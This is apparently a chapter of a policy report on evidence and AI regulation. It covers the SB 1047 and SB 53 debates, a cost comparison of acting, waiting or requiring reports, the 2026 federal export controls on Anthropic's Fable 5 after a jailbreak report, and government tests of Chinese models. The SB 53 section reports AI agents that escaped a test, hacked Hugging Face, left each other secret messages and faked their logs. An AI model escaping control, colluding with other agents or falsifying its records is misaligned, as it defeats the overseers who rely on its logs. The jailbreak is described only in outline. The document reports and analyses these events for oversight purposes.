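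They begin with disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also point out that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. The economists' disclosure models assume that a company already has the results and only chooses whether to show them. This problem is worse, because a company that follows the legal advice may have no record to show.

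Other biases arise without anyone intending them. Researchers pay more attention to a model's openly prejudiced remarks than to the subtler prejudice in its word associations, because the subtler kind is harder to measure. Big technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues count Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

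The Challenger space shuttle has been used as a warning about dangers without precedent. It flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and the good record had made people complacent. The example supports a narrower lesson, because people who took comfort from the record were misreading it. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, so the evidence they had supported caution.

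The best-known argument from Casper and colleagues is historical. In disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies that faced regulation funded biased science and repeatedly said that nobody knew enough to act. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess which ones concern AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, another from a paper against climate action, and the third from the letter Lofgren and her colleagues sent about SB 1047.

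Casper and colleagues conclude that the response to missing evidence should depend on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. These rules mainly produce information, so weak evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner. They list 15 of these evidence-seeking rules and compare how far seven jurisdictions had adopted them in February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, setting up a government institute that studies AI risks.

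### Limits of the tobacco comparison

The doctor in the quotation game testified a year after the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Anyone calling for more proof by then was ignoring many studies of smokers. SB 1047's opponents faced no comparable evidence in 2024, when independent scientists disagreed about whether AI models could cause mass casualties at all. Climate change is a closer comparison because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it, but they relied on well-tested physics. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of what a more capable AI model will do.

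The similar wording proves little, because people who call the evidence weak use the same words whether they are right or wrong. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. To learn how often a demand for proof misleads the public, a researcher would have to include cases in which it prevented an unnecessary rule. If opponents demand more proof in nine out of ten disputes whether or not the danger is real, an official can't learn anything about the danger from the demand.

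The quotations also appear without their context. In Lofgren's letter to Wiener, a nearly identical passage goes on to cite a federal report, prepared after public comment, that advised the government to monitor open models for now instead of restricting them. Casper and colleagues likewise present Newsom as opposed to acting on unobserved risks, but omit his statement that California could not wait for a catastrophe. They do warn readers not to judge people from quotations out of context.

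Casado's false alarms are the opposite case, and they should also be weighed by how much harm they did. The alarm over GPT-2 led OpenAI to release the model in stages, but the whole model was public within nine months. A mistaken statute could last much longer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports AI transparency laws but has cited the nuclear industry as an example of reactive and restrictive regulation, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

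The same article reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would hurt smaller companies. Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had interests of his own. But if a leading developer can benefit from alarm, then industry does not always gain from doubt, and companies may use evidence to exaggerate a danger as well as to hide it. Casper and colleagues discuss only how companies might hide danger.

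### The conflict-of-interest charge

Casper and colleagues also accused their opponents of hiding interests. They reported that five of the 17 signatories of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One, Joelle Pineau, was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others, including Li and Percy Liang, had co-founded AI or data companies. The document listed only the signatories' universities and research institutes. In October 2024 its website added a note that several signatories had unlisted affiliations and wrote in a personal capacity, but the note did not name the affiliations.

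The group's next joint article, in July 2025, did name companies. It listed Li's World Labs and Ion Stoica's board seats at Databricks and Anyscale, along with ties that Casper and colleagues had not raised, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for Nvidia. By listing these ties, the signatories in effect conceded that readers should have had this information, but not that it had influenced their argument.

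The evidence that undisclosed interests shaped *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* is weak. The proposal recommends transparency duties for the companies involved, which would be a strange choice if the aim were to protect them. In their own paper, Casper and colleagues also thank the proposal's two lead authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions about it. But readers in Sacramento had the proposal for only five days before the veto, and they could not have allowed for interests they did not know about.

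### Act, wait or ask for reports

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a state is considering a strict limit on a class of models for the next five years. The limit would cost $40 million a year in lost benefits. There is a 20 per cent chance that the models are dangerous, in which case they would do $100 million of harm a year, all of which the limit would prevent.

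If the state acts now and keeps the limit, it pays $200 million over the five years, whatever the truth is.

If the state waits a year, there is a 25 per cent chance that accidents or outside research will have settled the question. If the models have proved dangerous, the state imposes the limit for the remaining four years. If the question is still open, the state leaves the models alone, because an expected harm of $20 million a year is less than the cost of the limit. Waiting costs $20 million in expected harm in the first year. Over the remaining four years, it costs $32 million on average if the question is settled (a 20 per cent chance of paying $160 million for the limit) and $80 million if it is not. The expected total is $88 million.

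The third option is to require companies to report tests and incidents for the first year. If this costs them $2 million and raises the chance of a settled answer to 75 per cent, the expected total falls to $66 million.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200m | $88m | $66m |
| The chance of danger is 80% | $200m | $232m | $218m |
| The harm is $1 billion a year | $200m | $328m | $266m |
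| The reports reveal nothing new | $200m | $88m | $90m |
| The reports wrongly condemn 25% of harmless models | $200m | $88m | $98m |

The reporting duty does best under the first set of assumptions because it is cheap and often changes the decision. Acting now does best if the danger is probable or very large, since the state would otherwise suffer a year of harm before the reports arrived. If the chance of danger is 20 per cent, acting now does best once the harm exceeds about $670 million a year. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe can therefore reject a reporting law as too weak, even with no better evidence that the catastrophe will happen.

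Waiting is the best option if the reports are empty or misleading. The reporting duty would lose its advantage if false alarms led the state to limit more than about 17 per cent of harmless models. Casper and colleagues call the risk of a little unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is true at a cost of $2 million, but they do not count the losses from acting on wrong reports. They argue only that, if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers.

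The calculation also assumes that the state will act on the answer. If every legislator has already taken a side and will cite only the reports that support it, the duty costs $2 million and changes nothing. So the case for evidence-seeking rules depends on the decision-support account being at least partly true.

### From proof before rules to rules for evidence

During 2025, many of the people who had asked for better evidence began to support laws that would produce it. In January, the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed. The report classed scams and fake sexual images as already doing harm, and the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss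 of control as only partial.

Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Li was one of the group's three leaders, and Bommasani was a lead writer. The report states that evidence includes "not only observed harms" but also predictions from modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing. By this definition, Lofgren and Casado had asked for too narrow a kind of evidence. The definition also lets a legislature cite a simulated attack as a reason to act, and opponents will then dispute the simulation.

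In July, Bommasani and the other 16 signatories of the 2024 proposal published their new article with three more researchers. They noted that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used uncertainty to prevent action, and they did not repeat the demand for a high evidentiary standard. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. These proposals overlap heavily with the list in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, though the July article still favours research on marginal risk and its proposed duties are less detailed.

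California then enacted Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. He had introduced it in January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)*, five months before the working group reported. The first version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the disclosure duties in July. The order of events suggests that the group's analysis changed the bill. But Wiener had wanted a law on catastrophic risk since at least 2023, so the analysis seems to have influenced how he pursued that goal, not the goal itself, as Sabatier would have predicted. His office also had a tactical reason to cite the group, since Newsom had set it up. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

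Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law still applies to developers based partly on how much computing power they use for training, which is close to the feature he had criticised a year earlier. One explanation is that size is a poor test for which models to restrict but an adequate one for who must file a report, a distinction Casper and colleagues had drawn. Another is that a weaker bill met less opposition from industry.

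The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, asks signatories for more detail. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish their own and must follow it | Signatories write one and follow it, using methods that the code sets out |
| Before release | A public report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments | A model report to the European Commission's AI Office, with test results and the reasons why the developer considers the risk acceptable |
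| Incidents | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act, which also binds developers that do not sign |

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard for the disclosures. A developer need only explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised the law in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for addressing "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". But no AI model had killed 50 people, and the risks in SB 53 were as hypothetical as those in SB 1047. The difference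 between the bills was how much companies had to do about those risks.

### What SB 53 had produced by late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first serious test came that summer. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exploited a software flaw during an internal test, gained access to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an independent report by METR, the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

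The law's definitions help explain this. According to the National Law Review, reportable incidents include theft of a model or loss of control over one that results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include a model's use of deception against its developer to evade safety controls, and the faked logs look close to that. But under the statute, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which leaves room for argument. Late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

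Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That is plausible, because the vetoed bill counted it as an incident if a model acted autonomously, outside a user's request, and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But someone would have had to show that the risk had increased, and OpenAI might have disputed it.

The public therefore learned about the most important AI incident of the summer from a company's own account and an outside evaluator, not through the law California wrote to collect such evidence. Officials have published little evidence under that law so far. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office will not publish its first anonymised summary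 of incidents until 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was unclear whether companies were complying with the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

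OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has now asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. This is a rare case of a regulated company changing its public position after an unwelcome result of its own. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or it may have expected stricter rules and wanted to help write them.

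Other governments copied the approach before anyone could see its results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. In Europe, the code sends model and incident reports to the AI Office instead of the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how informative they are.

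*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, calls on California to make sure it hears about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to check what companies report. The guide lists contributors who have since moved to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and is now at Anthropic.

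## Government tests and the restriction of AI models

California's legislators chose to collect evidence before restricting any model. In June 2026 the federal government restricted two models through a private letter to one company, less than a day after officials heard about a test. In the same months, government testers measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and politicians with different aims quoted the results.

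### The letter to Anthropic

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary testing scheme. According to the text in the Federal Register, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Officials had 60 days, until August, to decide which models the scheme would cover. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government did not object.

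Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also develops its own models. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary directly. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency said it believed users could remove the safeguards.

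| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about its researchers' report |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
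| 15 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 26 June | The department allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

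### The officials' case and Anthropic's reply

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly". IAPP reported that a White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

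The officials' best argument is that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards could be serious even if the first people to use it did nothing that a weaker model could not do. The safeguards keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

Some officials may have had another reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, noted that nobody had explained what evidence supported this, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. The suspicion would explain why the letter covered foreign nationals and included Mythos 5 as well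 as Fable 5, and it would mean that Anthropic had spent the day arguing about the wrong evidence.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It called the finding narrow and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had set out in a statute.

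The company then gave the researchers' tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Fable 5 therefore added no marginal risk on these tasks.

Tasks that every model can do cannot show whether the technique also unlocks abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose" any such ability, which is a weaker claim than saying it could not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, in which testers would choose a real task that Mythos can do and GPT-5.5 cannot, then see whether people using the technique on Fable 5 succeed. Anthropic and the government both had the access needed to run this test, but neither included such a result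 in its public statements.

Anthropic sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day, and that nobody could remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at defence. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the report. She was not a neutral reader, because Anthropic had chosen her and she had spent years winning exemptions for defensive work from international export controls. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose decision she was criticising. Mowshowitz wrote that he had not seen anyone claim she was mistaken.

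Her prediction was partly right. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Nearly 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. Their daily experience of what other models could do was relevant, but they could not have known whether the report contained something worse.

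Outsiders could not settle the question because the evidence stayed private. There was good reason to withhold the bypass technique until Anthropic had blocked it, since it would have helped attackers. There was less reason to withhold how many attempts the researchers made, how often they succeeded, and how other models did on the same tasks. While the controls lasted, neither Amazon nor the government published any of this, and the NSA's review was also kept private. The hosts of the podcast Security Conversations discussed with Moussouris why the paper remained unpublished. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

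### Whether the test changed the decision

The test came before the restriction. The government had let the release go ahead, then reversed its position within a day of hearing from Amazon. On this evidence, the report was used instrumentally, meaning that it changed a particular decision, and it is one of the clearest such cases in AI policy.

The argument that this was a strategic use of evaluation starts with a dispute earlier that year, when the government named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Officials who already distrusted the company may have welcomed a reason to act against it. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national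 security.

The government's caution about capability extended beyond Anthropic. An official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reported. But OpenAI received that request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launching.

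Officials relied on very little evidence, and nobody outside the government can tell whether they chose it selectively. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). WIRED reports that the NSA did the review before the letter, and mentions CAISI's researchers only in the talks three days afterwards. Both accounts could be true if CAISI had examined the model before its release. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

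Amodei dismissed the Amazon report as narrow, and officials dismissed his comparison with other models. Anthropic at least re-ran the tasks and changed its safeguards, but its models were switched off, so it could hardly have ignored the report.

It is less clear why the controls ended. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June. He kept the block on Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards, presumably because the government could not vet the general public. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

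If the comparison with weaker models had persuaded officials, they would not have needed a new filter. The filter may have satisfied them, or they may have used the controls to obtain the promises. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers considered the original safeguards strong, and their opinion either came too late or was not decisive.

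### What notice and comment would have changed

Ordinary rule-making would have been too slow for a sudden emergency. A 30-day comment period and the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect add up to 60 days, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18. If the officials were right about the danger, attackers would have had two months to exploit it. The controls are better compared with a general rule that the department could have written before any model reached the level of Mythos.

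Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with questions that the department would have had to answer in such a rule. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations and the names of those who prepared them. They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all models by one standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the controls. If the department had proposed a rule, it would have had to publish its reasons in advance, and a court could have struck the rule down if the department ignored Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

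The department would also have had to choose a theory of when a government can restrict a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished a marginal-risk theory, under which a government can restrict a model only if it adds something to what an adversary could already get, from a capability theory, under which it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence would succeed under the marginal-risk theory and would be irrelevant under the capability theory. Hoefer thought that agencies would drift towards the capability theory because it is easier to administer than the marginal-risk theory, which requires current knowledge of every other model in the world. He also pointed out that CAISI already tests models, but that no published standard connects its findings to particular restrictions.

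Commenters would also have challenged the department's legal powers. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In an article on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown listed three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau had not treated remote access to software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau treat it as one, which suggests the bureau lacked that power. Mayer Brown did think the public record gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

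With a public procedure, Anthropic would have known the threshold before it released Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers would have known what they needed to show. This would not have guaranteed a different result, since the department could have read every comment and still set its threshold just below Mythos. The companies with the most money and lawyers would also probably have written the longest comments.

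Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the letter could make developers less open with the government. If a company expects a restriction within a day of reporting a weakness, it has a reason not to look for weaknesses.

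### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, so the government cannot switch them off. CAISI has published a series of tests of these models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields; two of the benchmarks were not public. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, as one would for students and exam questions. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 200 points means the stronger model has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

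| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software translation (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

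CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek's own report had suggested that the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and in research-level science, but was far behind on the benchmarks in the first three rows of the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

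The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each field an equal share of the total and split that share equally among the field's benchmarks. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those counted for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics contest counted for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks with the widest gaps made up half of the total. CAISI also had to estimate DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but a tester who cared mainly about science and mathematics could have found almost no gap.

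CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that an advocate for American companies would have preferred to omit. In 2025 CAISI had reported the opposite about an earlier DeepSeek model.

Observers also disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, although CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted this with an index from the private testing firm Artificial Analysis that showed a roughly constant gap, and remarked that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

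The two trends can also both be right, because the gap can grow in points while staying the same in months. Suppose the best American models gain 20 points a month and the best Chinese models are eight months behind, a gap of 160 points. If American progress speeds up to 40 points a month and the delay stays at eight months, the gap doubles to 320 points.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

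In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and a few days before it was due to become available for download.

The testers first used a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious result possible, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average. Because the benchmark has only 41 independent tasks, Kimi K3's true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, which is far below the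 American models' rate.

In the second test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if given access to the network. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

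The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public versions refuse many requests to carry out attacks, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The scores therefore rank the models by capability, and a criminal choosing a tool might rank them differently.

### How politicians used the results

According to a commentary on Damus (2026), Lutnick posted that the test showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and credited American innovators. The statement is accurate, but he left out the model's success in attacking the simulated network, its weak safeguards and the testers' description of their work as preliminary.

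Three weeks later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick and quoted the same assessment. Khanna (2026) cited the finding that the safeguards had not prevented attacks, but left out the low scores on the Chrome benchmark. The two men each took a correct finding from one test, as the supporter and the opponent did in the invented case. Lutnick used his to argue that policy was working, and Khanna used his to argue that the government was neglecting a danger.

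In 2025 CAISI tested whether DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's positions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that they gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included such results, and asked why. CAISI may have stopped running the tests, or someone may have chosen not to release the results, and his letter does not establish which.

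South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) quoted the US report's description of the Chinese models as "adversary AI". The Danish and British experiments suggest that such a label changes how people interpret the numbers presented with it.

### The House committees' report

On 29 April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into Chinese AI models, having concluded that the models were dangerous before they collected the evidence. The title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), described the risks as "posed by PRC AI models". According to Lokmat Times (2026), a statement at the launch said that two American companies' decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical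 infrastructure Americans use every day".

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November, describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how companies acquire them and whether American businesses have good alternatives. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex that critics cannot check.

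The chairmen's foreword cites government testers for the claim that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. The House Committee on Homeland Security relies on an unnamed American developer for the more alarming claim that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. American developers compete with Zhipu, so this source is an interested party. The chairmen conclude that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity. By their own account, Mythos Preview was five months old at the time, so the evidence they cite shortens the gap from six months to five.

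One of the report's main findings is that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Testers do have trouble finding hidden behaviour, but a reader who accepts the finding without naming a better test can treat any result as proof of danger, by assuming that a good one means the test missed something.

The recommendations are less one-sided than the launch statement. The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. Their first recommendation is to build one. The investigation may have taught the chairmen something about how to respond to the threat without changing their view of the threat itself, as Sabatier's account of coalitions would predict. Committee reports are not binding, so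 it is too early to ask whether the tests changed a rule.

A critic in Just Security agreed that the threat was real but rejected both banning Chinese models and ignoring them. The critic instead proposed direct action against Chinese developers and more testing to give government and industry evidence for managing the risks.

### Why "behind" supports opposite policies

A measurement of how many months Chinese models are behind can, on its own, support at least four different policy arguments.

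| | For a restriction | Against a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are far behind | Keep the best American models from foreign users, who have no equal substitute | Leave Chinese models alone, since they add little danger |
| Chinese models are close behind | Limit Chinese models in American systems before they become as capable as the best | Leave American models available, since a restriction buys only a few months and deprives defenders |

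Moussouris made the last argument when she wrote that models beyond the reach of US export controls would match Fable 5 within months. The House chairmen cited the same small gap in capability to argue for action on Chinese models. The two positions are compatible because a government can more easily discourage its own companies from using a foreign model than stop foreigners from downloading it.

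UK AISI treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on a network attack. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. But closed models improved sharply in April 2026, and the institute warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would keep up with that improvement.

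Politicians quoted other estimates. Khanna's letter in August mentioned experts who thought China was only three to six months behind in frontier AI. The House chairmen's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a gap of about five months in building exploits.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Gap | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months | Widening in its chart |
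| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | Narrower than in 2025 |
| Experts mentioned by Khanna, August 2026 | General ability | 3 to 6 months | |
| Developer cited by the House Committee on Homeland Security, September 2026 | Building exploits | About 5 months | |

These figures cannot be combined into a single trend, because they come from different tasks and different models, and Khanna did not name his experts. An advocate can still cite an official document for either three months or eight. An official who wants to know how long hospitals and banks have to prepare should use the cybersecurity figures, because general ability can advance faster than skill at breaking into networks. Even the British figures are counted from a closed model's public release, so they leave out any earlier period in which its developer and a few partners could already use it for defence.

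## Company test results and the independence of evaluators

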